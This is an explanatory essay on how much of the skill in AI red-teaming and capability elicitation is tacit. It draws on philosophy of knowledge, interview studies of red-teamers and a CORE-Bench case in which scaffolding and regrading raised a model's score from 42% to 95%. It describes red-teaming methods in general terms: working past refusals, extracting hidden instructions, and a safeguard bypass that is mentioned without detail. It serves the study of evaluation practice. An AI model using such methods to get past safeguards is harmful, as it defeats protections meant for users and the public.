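# Tacit skill in AI red-teaming and capability elicitation, and how far it can be written down, examined or certified

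## What are red-teaming and capability elicitation, and what makes knowledge tacit?

Red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do on a trained model to get its best performance on a task, so that they do not underestimate its abilities. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators use both to judge how dangerous a model is. Both depend on people who have learned, largely through practice, where a model is likely to fail, when to persist with a task it seems unable to do, and when a surprising score means that the test is broken. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, meaning that a person uses it but has not stated it, or cannot. How far outsiders can trust a test result depends partly on how much of the testers' skill is tacit and whether anyone could write it down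 or examine it.

The term "red team" comes from American military war games, in which a blue team fought an enemy red team. Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which people with hacking skills try to break into a particular system. Its meaning in AI is less settled. In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing with people from academia, government and industry. They discussed exercises in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then try one prompt after another (a prompt is the text a user gives the model) until the model does it. Participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. Some researchers object that the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker.

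A red-teamer looks for a model's failures, while an evaluator doing elicitation tries to get the model to succeed and will change almost anything around it to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Evaluators may also put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. If they do this badly, they leave an elicitation gap, which is the difference between the performance they obtained and what better elicitation would have obtained.

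People often use the two terms interchangeably, as CSET noted after its workshop. One practical reason is that measuring a capability can require red-teaming. A model trained to refuse questions about toxins, for example, will score close to zero on a test of toxin knowledge until a red-teamer gets past the refusals. But a successful attack shows that the safeguards can fail, while a high score shows that the model has an ability someone could draw out. For tests of safeguards, CSET suggested running an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one, which would help testers distinguish what the model can do from how well its safeguards work.

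Official usage has since become tidier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a section on capability elicitation and leaves red-team testing out of its scope. (The American standards body NIST has yet another name for elicitation, "performance optimisation".)

In both red-teaming and elicitation, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Similarly, a high score is good evidence that a model can do a task, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or tool might have changed the outcome. High scores can also mislead. The Network warns of overfitting, where evaluators adjust their methods so closely to one set of questions that the model would do worse on fresh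 ones. Still, the reassuring results, where an attack failed or the model could not do a task, depend most on the skill of whoever ran the test.

### An elicitation run, step by step

A benchmark called CORE-Bench provides a real case from late 2025. Each task gives a model the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the model has to set up the code, run it, and answer questions about the paper's results.

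A model given only the questions in a bare prompt cannot run the code, so it can only guess at the numbers. It needs tools and a scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares models under matched conditions, had built CORE-Agent as the standard scaffold for this benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the same model in a different scaffold, the company's programming tool Claude Code. The leaderboard team spent three days checking his findings and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score rose to 78%.

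To find out why a model failed a task, an evaluator reads the transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did during the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a critical skill, and the company's engineers do not take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. On CORE-Bench, a closer look at the tasks still marked as failures turned up faults in the marking. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should nearly always fall. The width of the interval depends on how much the runs differ, so when the code produced the same number every time, the interval shrank to a point and a tiny difference in the decimals counted as an error. In one case the expected answer was 96.124991…, and 96.12 was rejected. Other tasks were worded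 so loosely that the model could interpret them in a valid way and still be marked wrong. One task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

The team regraded eight tasks as correct and dropped the impossible one, which raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed. Most of the failures that remained after the change of scaffold were artifacts, meaning that they were caused by faults in the test, the tooling or the scoring rather than by limits in the model's ability.

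So one model had scores of 42%, 78% and 95%, and a reader who sees only one of them needs to know how the evaluators got it. The leaderboard team concluded that companies should disclose their scaffolds. It is harder to find a rule that would have led an evaluator to the right scaffold in advance. Using the developer's own scaffold would have worked here, but the slightly older Opus 4.1 did almost ten percentage points better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The team offered a couple of hypotheses but said it was unsure why.

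Some of this know-how can be codified, meaning written down as rules, procedures, checklists or software that others can follow. For example, Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. The AI Security Institute has codified part of its practice in a checklist, yet its staff describe elicitation as "part science, part craft" and say that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. They treat the more intuitive and creative parts of the work as norms that are still evolving among the people who do it.

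### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how, and they ride bicycles without knowing what keeps them up. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explained that a rider who is tipping over must steer towards the lean, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of the lean. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

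In Polanyi's explanation, a skilled person is aware of things in two ways, attending to one thing while relying on many others that they usually cannot list. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, extended this to diagnosis, where textbooks list the symptoms of each disease but a student has to learn at the bedside how to apply them. Spotting a broken test in a long transcript seems like a similar skill, but it would take evidence to show whether testers rely on clues they cannot name.

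An experiment that Polanyi cited shows how knowledge can be tacit for one person and plain to another. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not correctly identify the syllables when asked. The experimenters could have written down the list. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can likewise identify some of the muscular acts in a skill that its owner could never describe, and that this may help in training. But he thought such studies cannot supply the knack of putting the acts together.

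Polanyi also claimed, much more broadly, that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable, because a reader has to understand any text and understanding is itself tacit. This may well be right, but it applies to a railway timetable as much as to a guide to red-teaming, so it can't show that red-teaming is especially hard to write down.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) describes a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim. The poor player memorises and can recite them all, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position. Another rule about when to use the maxims doesn't help, since he would also have to apply that rule and could do so stupidly. If acting intelligently always required first consulting a rule intelligently,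 that consultation would itself require consulting another rule, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

Ryle thought that the principles of people who already know how to cook or fish can be extracted and printed, and he gave Mrs Beeton's recipes and Izaak Walton's writing on angling as examples. Such books help learners, but they don't contain the skill itself, which exists in the activity. People show that they know how to cook by making good dishes.

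Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is distinct from knowing that. Ryle's view that they are distinct was long the received one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How*. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the present debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The answer doesn't seem to matter much for training and checking testers, because on either theory a chess player can memorise the maxims and still lose.

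### Unwritten, unwritable, unexaminable

Someone who calls a skill tacit may mean that it is unwritten, in that nobody has put it into a document a newcomer could use. They may also mean that it is unwritable, a stronger claim, since it implies that no document would be enough to make a newcomer competent. Or they may mean that it is unexaminable, so that no test could tell people who have the skill from people who lack it. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them entails the next, as driving a car shows.

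A skill that nobody has written down may still be possible to write down. Plenty of knowledge stays unwritten because it is secret, because writing takes time, or because nobody noticed that it mattered, and the sociologist Harry Collins has a separate category for such knowledge. For example, a driver may know that the clutch in the family car bites late and that the road by the school floods after rain. Nobody has written this down, but it would fit on a card in the glovebox.

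A manual alone can't teach someone to judge whether there is time to pull out in front of an oncoming van. Polanyi described a learner who memorises a driving manual without ever having seen a car. That learner still has to find out at the wheel what the words mean in practice, and only then can they drive without thinking about the text. Yet licensing authorities can examine this skill. An examiner sits in the passenger seat, gives directions and notes the faults. The candidate doesn't have to explain how they judged a gap, and the examiner doesn't have to know. We would expect this from Ryle's account, in which know-how shows itself in performance. A written paper on the rules of the road tests something different, and a person can pass it and still drive dangerously.

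The comparison is limited because a road test is fairly easy to mark. Anyone in the car can see a missed stop sign, but someone examining an evaluator may not know what the model under test can do, and so may have nothing to mark the evaluator's answer against. This difficulty affects any practical examination of testers, and it would remain even if testers could put all of their skill into words, because it comes from the lack of a known right answer.

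The remedy depends on which claim is true. If the skill is merely unwritten, the remedy is better documents. If it can't be written down but can be examined, it makes more sense to watch evaluators work on a model whose abilities the examiner already knows. If nobody could even examine it, outsiders would have little to rely on besides an evaluator's reputation and asking a second team to repeat the test.

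Regulators, companies and institutes are writing standards for testing, but if reliable testing depends on unwritten skill, a poor test can meet a written standard. The 42% score on CORE-Bench came from a careful process. The benchmark's makers had validated the papers by hand, and the leaderboard team had used one scaffold to compare models fairly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. This is sensible, but an evaluator who never thinks of trying another scaffold has no change to record. An underestimate does little harm on a benchmark about reproducing papers. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, it could place a dangerous model below the level at which its developer would add safeguards, even if the test met the written standard.

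## What do skilled testers know that their written methods leave out?

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes most red-teaming of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media) as a four-step process. Someone gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyses the results. The researchers based this summary on 26 interviews and on three public red-teaming events that they observed as participants. But nearly all of the skill lies in drawing out the undesirable behaviour, and a newcomer could not learn from the summary how to start.

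### Who the researchers asked

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the earliest study of what testers do at that point. Its interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so it describes an early period of the practice. The researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, many of them for fun, including professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They used grounded theory, which means they developed their theory from the interviews instead of using the interviews to test one. After the first interview, they began asking people to share their screens and think aloud while attacking a model live, hoping to capture tacit knowledge. They concluded that the craft depends on such knowledge, and cited participants' talk of intuition, alchemy and magic.

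Words like "magic" may only show how strange the models seemed that winter. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the same interviews, so a good deal of what the participants knew was fairly easy to write down. But the list doesn't supply what one participant called "snap judgments about what techniques will work." Ryle's poor chess player likewise knew the maxims but couldn't judge how to apply them.

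For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it in technology companies, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. So the study is better evidence of what the job is like than of what experts know.

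*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is about the datasets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful output. It reports interviews with 22 people, all with a background in computer science and 15 of them PhD students. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused other people's.

Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what members of the team learned from them. It is the company's account of its own work, with five case studies and no outside observer.

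This evidence comes from fewer than a hundred interviews and one company's reflections, and it is mostly people's descriptions of their own work. Researchers have trouble getting better access. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and only three agreed to talk. The researchers acknowledged that watching people work might uncover tacit skills, but companies keep their red-teaming confidential and academics usually do the same until they publish. To discourage idealised memories, the researchers asked participants about datasets and papers that were already public.

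People who are good at something often explain it wrongly. A confident cyclist, for example, might give a mistaken theory of balance. An early red-teamer suggested that a successful attempt might have been reverse psychology and added, "Anyway, it seems to have worked." The success is good evidence of skill even though the explanation is a guess. These studies are all about red-teaming, so they apply to capability elicitation only where the two jobs need the same skill, which seems likely for persistence and less likely for judging harm.

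Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and compared their instructions along thirteen dimensions. They could use only public material. Some organisations publish their instructions in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Organisers may also have answered testers' questions in person without recording the answers. Know-how missing from a published method could therefore be tacit, or it could be written in a private file.

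Testers describe five kinds of judgement: where to look, how to read a response, when to stop, how serious a result is, and what to do when the model changes.

### Choosing where to look

A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can try everything. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 20 of whom thought of red-teaming as a search through the space of possible inputs. The other two treated it more like a sorting task, in which the tester looks for offensive or contradictory output. The 20 judged their work by the share of attacks that succeeded, how much of the space they had covered and how varied their prompts were. These measures help to assess a search once it is under way, but a tester still has to decide where to begin.

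The decision often comes from somebody else's dataset. One participant found that most of the more than one hundred harmful actions in a widely used dataset were rewordings of the same few. People who reused a dataset also tended to adopt its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

Microsoft's team starts from the damage a system could do in the real world and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, if a small model cannot understand a certain kind of input, attacks that rely on that input are a waste of time. This advice is useful and easy to write down, but a tester who follows it still has to foresee real-world damage, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say is often difficult.

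In some Chinese organisations, testers had little room for judgement. One tester for a social media platform worked from a list of keywords divided among a team of four, who discussed only their assigned words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The same expert remembered a manager who instead told testers, "Use your imaginations," because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. Neither the list nor the manager's instruction would help a beginner choose what to try.

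Some testers in the study by Ren and colleagues picked up informal hints from developers about how a model worked. People often learn a trade this way, but one participant thought it made red-teamers less creative, because once they knew how the developers had trained the model, they looked for faults along the same lines, where the model was already defended.

The early red-teamers learned where to look mostly by using models a great deal, including for games and recipes. One said he was "full of ideas" as soon as he had an actual goal. Written instructions can supply a goal, but they differ widely in how narrow it is. Feffer and colleagues found instructions ranging from a request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories.

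The researchers then tested whether the wording of the instructions affects how often attacks succeed. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to produce 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The broadest and the most specific descriptions of harm both led to more successful attacks than the ones in between. Instructions with examples did better, while instructions that defined harm explicitly did worse.

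The finding about detail is stronger than the one about length, examples and definitions, because the researchers varied the detail themselves. The other features came with the original five texts, which also differed in many other ways. The attacker was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how a person would have read the same words. An experienced tester might ignore a bad instruction. Still, the experiment suggests that adding something that looks helpful to a written method, such as a definition, could make the results worse.

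### Reading a response for a near miss

A failed attempt may have come close, and a tester who notices this can build on it. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed described reading the output, looking for problems, and working backwards to the part of the prompt that might have caused each one. Another had learned to recognise when an attempt was not worth continuing. Once the model had put werewolves in a story, he said, it would never get back to what he wanted, and he had to undo his steps until the werewolves were gone.

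The researchers compared this to reflection-in-action, a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. A practitioner facing an unfamiliar case tries something, sees what happens, and revises their idea of the problem. Each prompt is then both an attempt to succeed and a way to learn how the model behaves.

Testers say responses are often hard to classify. A model may refuse in its first sentence and then give a harmful answer. Only part of a reply may be acceptable, or a prompt may work once and fail on the next try. Participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues struggled to decide whether to count such cases as successes.

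A written method needs some way to count near misses. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, evaluation ranged from a yes-or-no flag after the event to a numerical score that feeds into the next attempt. A yes-or-no flag records a near miss as a failure. A score can preserve some of the difference if its designer knew what a near miss looks like.

Two of the dataset researchers described how they acquired that knowledge. One read a model's outputs by hand until he saw patterns, then wrote instructions so that a stronger model could grade the rest. The other read samples to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving" and changed his algorithm accordingly. The first researcher's grading instructions are written down and anyone can use them, but if a new model fails in a new way, someone will have to read its outputs by hand again.

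Most of this learning was trial and error. One early red-teamer described a kind of trance in which he would spend an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to try. Some participants got clearer feedback by writing a test system's hidden instructions themselves, including a secret for the model to keep, so they knew for certain whether an attempt had extracted it. Testers attacking a company's finished product usually can't check their reading of the model's responses this way, which makes it harder for them to learn from mistakes and for anyone else to tell how well they read those responses.

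### Deciding when to persist and when to stop

Inie and colleagues found no clear stopping rule among their participants, who stopped when the output was good enough for their purposes. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, one participant said yes and could not think of a time when he and his colleagues had failed.

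Someone with that record has good reason to carry on after twenty failed attempts. A beginner without one may take the same failures as proof that the model is safe. But the experienced tester's confidence came from the models of early 2023, and it could mislead him on a model that is harder to break. In elicitation, the same confidence could lead an evaluator to spend weeks on a task that the model cannot do.

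Written methods usually replace this judgement with a budget. The exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some automated methods stop after a fixed number of queries or when the results stop changing much. Every organisation needs a budget, and having one makes exercises easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that another day of testing would have found nothing.

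One part of persistence is easy to write down. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, testers can send it many times. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repetition lets testers estimate how often a result occurs, but they still have to judge when to give up on a prompt and try a different approach.

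Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think the work has a natural end, because no system is completely secure. They argue that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. This seems right to me as a principle for security, but testers still have to judge when they have reached that point.

 
To decide when to stop, a red team now has to estimate how much effort a real attacker would spend.

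Testers may not get to decide when testing ends. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team was testing weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors feeding the AI system. Leaders, whom he described as furious, ordered the team to halt its attacks. In most of these organisations red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. A reader could not learn why testing ended from a report that gave only the number of days spent on it.

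### Judging how serious a result is

A model can answer a dangerous question without giving dangerous information. One of the dataset researchers pointed out that a model asked for bomb-making instructions might give inaccurate or fictional ones. He was unsure whether to count such an answer as harmful because the model had complied, or only if the instructions would work.

Other cases depended on law and culture. Participants disagreed with dataset labels, or were unsure themselves, about whether printing a pop star's lyrics breached copyright. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he thought the labels were wrong. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law at home was different.

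This part of the skill often comes from outside red-teaming. Microsoft's team uses AI models to grade simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but turns to specialists in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons when neither its own members nor a model can assess the risk. Many testers don't have that help. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), a critique of the field, notes that many red-teamers lack training in law, ethics, linguistics and other subjects beyond their technical speciality.

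Some red-teaming projects have no written definition of harm, while others have long taxonomies with criteria for each category. Even a long taxonomy can leave a tester unsure whom it is meant to protect. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers about this, they got vague and inconsistent answers. One red-teamer said teenagers, and another said only the customers of the company's shopping platform.

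Microsoft's team has tried to write down how testers should judge a chatbot's response to a user in distress. It was drafting guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, including scenarios to try, examples of acceptable and risky responses, and possible harms arranged by severity. The examples are probably the most useful part, because testers can compare new responses with them even without a complete definition of what is acceptable. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also want testers to ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable. Two careful people could answer that differently, so the guidelines would need to explain how to handle disagreements.

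### Starting again with a new model

Developers keep changing their models, so a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow. The early red-teamers saw attacks stop working from week to week while the interviews were still under way. Inie and colleagues noticed that specific techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them, and they expected much of their own list to be obsolete by publication.

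Experience with one kind of system doesn't always carry over to the next. A professional red-teamer recalled that his team attacked its first systems with a methodical framework from academic research. When the team moved on to systems that produced text, it started over and did what people on Twitter had been doing for the previous six months.

Those people learned from each other. One participant thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who swapped odd results in group chats and built on each other's ideas. He compared it to improvised comedy. Professional red-teamers from different employers had an invitation-only Slack group. A newcomer to such a group could see what others were trying that week, well before anyone put it in a paper.

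Most participants in the study had no organised way of tracking their prompts or the models' responses, and many thought they should have one. One said that his progress was stored in his brain and in a jumble of notes. Nobody had taken the time to write this knowledge down, but nothing in the study suggests that they couldn't have.

Microsoft's team is much more organised. For each attack it records the system, the kind of person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness, the likely damage and the steps needed to reproduce the attack. In one published case, the team describes a two-step procedure for getting past a model's safeguards, but says only that it tested "a variety of techniques" to find it. Its internal notes may well contain more. Once the developer fixes that weakness, the two steps are of little use, and a tester facing the next model would learn more from the failed attempts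 and why the team abandoned them.

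## Which parts of this skill could be written down in principle?

Microsoft's red team could probably write down which attacks it abandoned and why, but its members would find it harder to write down how they decide that a chatbot's reply to a distressed user is harmful. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separated cases like these by asking what stops people from making their knowledge explicit. Relational (weak) tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people deal with one another. Somatic (medium) tacit knowledge depends on how the human body and brain work, and collective (strong) tacit knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. Collins thought people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but he could not foresee how anyone would do this for the collective kind.

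A single skill usually contains all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Charles Lowney gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, but Collins objected in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a craft nearly always mixes the three. Learners can't easily tell them apart, because they acquire each kind by spending time with someone who already has it.

Collins published his book twelve years before ChatGPT came out, so placing testers' skills in his categories takes some interpretation. In the interviews, red-teamers sometimes explain why a piece of know-how wasn't written down, which is good evidence that it is relational. The interviews help much less in deciding what is somatic or collective.

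### What testers could tell each other but don't

Some relational knowledge is kept secret. Collins interviewed laser scientists who answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and one of them said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Traditional Japanese potters expected apprentices to steal their secrets by watching, and an apprentice who asked a question might be asked why he hadn't been looking.

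Like the laser scientists, who were protecting a lead over their rivals, red-teamers keep secrets. They have commercial reasons, but a published attack can also help someone do harm, so even a tester who is willing to share may have good reason to withhold it.

Collins counted a secret as tacit partly because nobody had written it down. By that standard, a confidential manual in a company's files is explicit, even though outsiders need permission to read it. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) concentrates on relational knowledge because cases like this make the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge less clear.

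Other things are easier to point at than to describe. Collins called this ostensive knowledge, and he had in mind objects and practices too complicated for anyone to absorb from a description. A near miss in a transcript may be similar, though this is an inference from how testers describe their work. An experienced tester can highlight the sentence where the model started to give way and send it to a colleague with a comment. This is much easier than pointing things out in a laboratory, where the learner might have to walk around the apparatus or see it taken apart.

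Collins also described an old warehouseman who could not list where everything was but could find any part on request. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but this may not be worth the expense if he is reliable. The early red-teamer who kept his progress in his head and a jumble of notes was in much the same position. Microsoft's team records the details of each attack, which gives it the equivalent of the catalogue.

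Even a teacher who wants to explain everything will leave things out, because nobody knows exactly what a learner already knows. Collins called this mismatched saliences. It ends when the teacher realises what the learner didn't know. When testers in a red-teaming exercise have to ask the organisers a question, the organisers learn of something their written instructions took for granted.

The last kind of relational knowledge is unrecognised knowledge, where a person does something that matters without knowing that it matters. Some of the physicists Collins studied built working lasers by copying a design with short wires, before anyone understood why the wires had to be short. Something similar could easily happen in elicitation. An evaluator who had only used CORE-Agent would have benefited from its unexplained advantage with Claude Opus 4.1 without knowing about it, and so would have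 had nothing to report.

Calling this knowledge is a little odd. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton objected that nobody in the laser case seems to have known anything about the length of the wire, since they got it right by copying. If he is right, part of what looks like an evaluator's skill may be a lucky habit. Whether it is skill or habit, a manual would omit it until somebody tried a different scaffold and compared the scores.

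Recordings can help people notice such habits. Amidon (2022), in *Troubling the Tacit*, described a firefighting crew who kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds while searching a building in a training exercise. Afterwards they remembered moving continuously and could not explain the pauses. When Amidon matched the sound to the video, he found that they had stopped every time their commander came on the radio. The crew then explained that they couldn't hear him while working.

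The physician Stephen Henry, who reviewed Collins's book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, had used recordings in a similar way. He and his colleagues filmed routine medical appointments, then interviewed the doctors and patients about the footage. Henry judged that most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, things they had failed to notice at the time. He had nearly finished the study before he read Collins, so he sorted the comments into Collins's categories afterwards. The study is still the closest thing here to a test of those categories on a skilled job done mostly in words.

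Testers already have transcripts of every prompt the model received, but these don't show which prompts a tester typed and deleted, or which reply they spent five minutes rereading. To capture that, researchers would need to record the tester's screen and interview them soon afterwards.

Collins thought people could make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once. To do that, they would have to give up secrets, know what is in each other's heads, and discover every cause they currently exploit by accident. A guide to red-teaming can therefore keep improving but will never be complete.

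### Hunches and trained perception

Collins's main example of somatic knowledge is balancing on a bicycle. He pointed out that cyclists can't use Polanyi's steering formula because they can't apply it quickly enough. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a rider would topple slowly enough to look up the right steering angle in a booklet. A robot with fast enough reactions could follow the formula on Earth.

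Red-teaming requires very little of this beyond typing, which is another of Collins's examples. He could touch-type accurately but could not write out the keyboard layout from memory.

A better candidate is trained pattern recognition, since Collins included the brain in the somatic category. Chess grand masters see patterns they can't fully explain. IBM's computer Deep Blue instead beat them mainly by calculating more moves ahead, and Collins thought a human with a hundred years for each move could play that way too. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't copy the grand masters' own method, perhaps with something like a set of templates, but in 2010 nobody knew how to build such templates.

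Classing the early red-teamer's snap judgements about which techniques would work as somatic knowledge is speculative. They seem similar to a chess grandmaster's, but nobody has shown that he relied on clues he could not have named, and he had no time limit like a player in a timed game. If a tester can reread a reply slowly and say which clues they used, the knowledge was relational all along. Only testers who still can't say after a careful second look are good candidates for the somatic category.

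Even then, the fit is awkward. *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge* (Soler and Zwart, 2013) argued that Collins's scheme seems to have no place for tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual. A hunch about a language model seems to be both. Collins could reply that a hunch is bodily because it happens in the brain, but the bodily category would then be too broad to help much with teaching the skill.

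Collins also counted building a machine that can do a task as a way of making the knowledge explicit. Thornton found this strange, because a robot cyclist in a laboratory doesn't change what an ordinary cyclist knows or can put into words. The objection matters for red-teaming, where people already build programs to attack models automatically. If such a program found everything that an expert finds, it would be enough for a company that only wanted a list of failures. But a beginner would still have nothing to read, and an examiner would still not know what to look for in a candidate.

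### What counts as harm, or as a fair test

Riding a bicycle in traffic is different in Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing, even though balancing one is the same everywhere. On Collins's first visit to China, his driver saved a few hundred metres by leaving an elevated highway down the on-ramp, and the vehicles coming up moved to either side to let the car through. The Chinese passengers did not find this unusual. Collins could describe the general idea, that all the drivers share responsibility for avoiding a crash, and he saw the same idea in Italy. But nobody could learn to drive in either country from that description, and Chinese driving habits would not work in Rome.

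Collins used a thought experiment to show why a longer description would not help. Someone tries to capture conversational English in a table of questions and answers, each pair 200 characters long. With about 100 possible characters, there are 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Collins then supposed that somebody had managed to pick out all the sensible pairs. The table would still describe the language at only one moment. A table from the 1940s would sound wrong today unless someone who knew how people now talk kept correcting it, and then that person would be supplying the social knowledge.

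A list of harmful prompts with a verdict beside each one is a small table of this kind. The red-teamers' doubts about song lyrics and cannabis may reflect collective knowledge, but some may have simpler causes. For example, a lawyer could have answered much of the question about lyrics.

Deciding whether a test is fair also seems to rest on shared standards. Most scientists would have accepted the rounding differences that CORE-Bench marked as errors. Collins similarly argued that a machine can knead dough, but somebody has to decide when a loaf is good enough. A rule that accepts answers to two decimal places is easy to write, and a good benchmark should have one, but it won't help if the next dispute is about an ambiguous question.

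It is harder to say whether persistence could be written down. Collins printed two paragraphs of scrambled words, one in normal word order and the other with the order jumbled too. He expected readers to keep going with the first and give up on the second, and he attributed this to their familiarity with written English and academic argument. A tester deciding whether to try a twenty-first prompt may draw on a similar sense of what is worth the effort. But Collins's readers could assume he had a reason for printing the puzzle, while a tester facing repeated refusals has no similar assurance that continuing is worthwhile. The right stopping point depends on facts about the model, and better measurements could reveal some of them.

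Language models have made part of Collins's argument out of date. In 2010 he could not foresee a machine that would absorb social conventions well enough to use language in context, although he allowed that a genius might change this. Models now hold conversations, take context into account and read scrambled text. Their developers achieved this by training them on large amounts of human writing, without first writing down the rules. So it may be possible to automate much of the judgement of harm, as Microsoft's team already does for hate speech, even if nobody can put it in a manual. People still have to decide whether the automated judgements are right, and check again when standards change.

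The sociologist Stephen Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), rejected Collins's category of collective tacit knowledge. He argued that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn through interaction, which doesn't require any knowledge that belongs to the group itself. The early red-teamers who swapped odd results in group chats fit Turner's description, since each could have picked up slightly different habits from the others. The two theories have much the same consequence for someone writing a guide, since both imply that a newcomer needs contact with people who do the work. But if Turner is right, experts who disagree may have no common standard for a guide to capture.

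The contact could be mostly conversation. Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and eventually passed a test in which he had to answer questions as one of them would, though he had made no significant contribution to their experiments. He called this ability interactional expertise. An official who oversees red-teamers might acquire something similar by talking to them regularly, without learning to break a model.

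### If know-how is knowledge of facts

Ryle held that knowing how is an ability rather than knowledge of a truth. His view would help explain why reading a guide is not enough. Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued against it in *Knowing How*. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. An expert red-teamer would then know a set of facts, and it seems that those facts could be written down.

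On Stanley and Williamson's theory, know-how is knowledge of facts, but a person must also grasp those facts in a practical way, so a manual could still fail to teach it. Somebody who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way to ride" may have the right fact in mind and still fall off. Some of these facts may also have no useful wording beyond "do it like this", said while demonstrating, as with Collins's ostensive knowledge.

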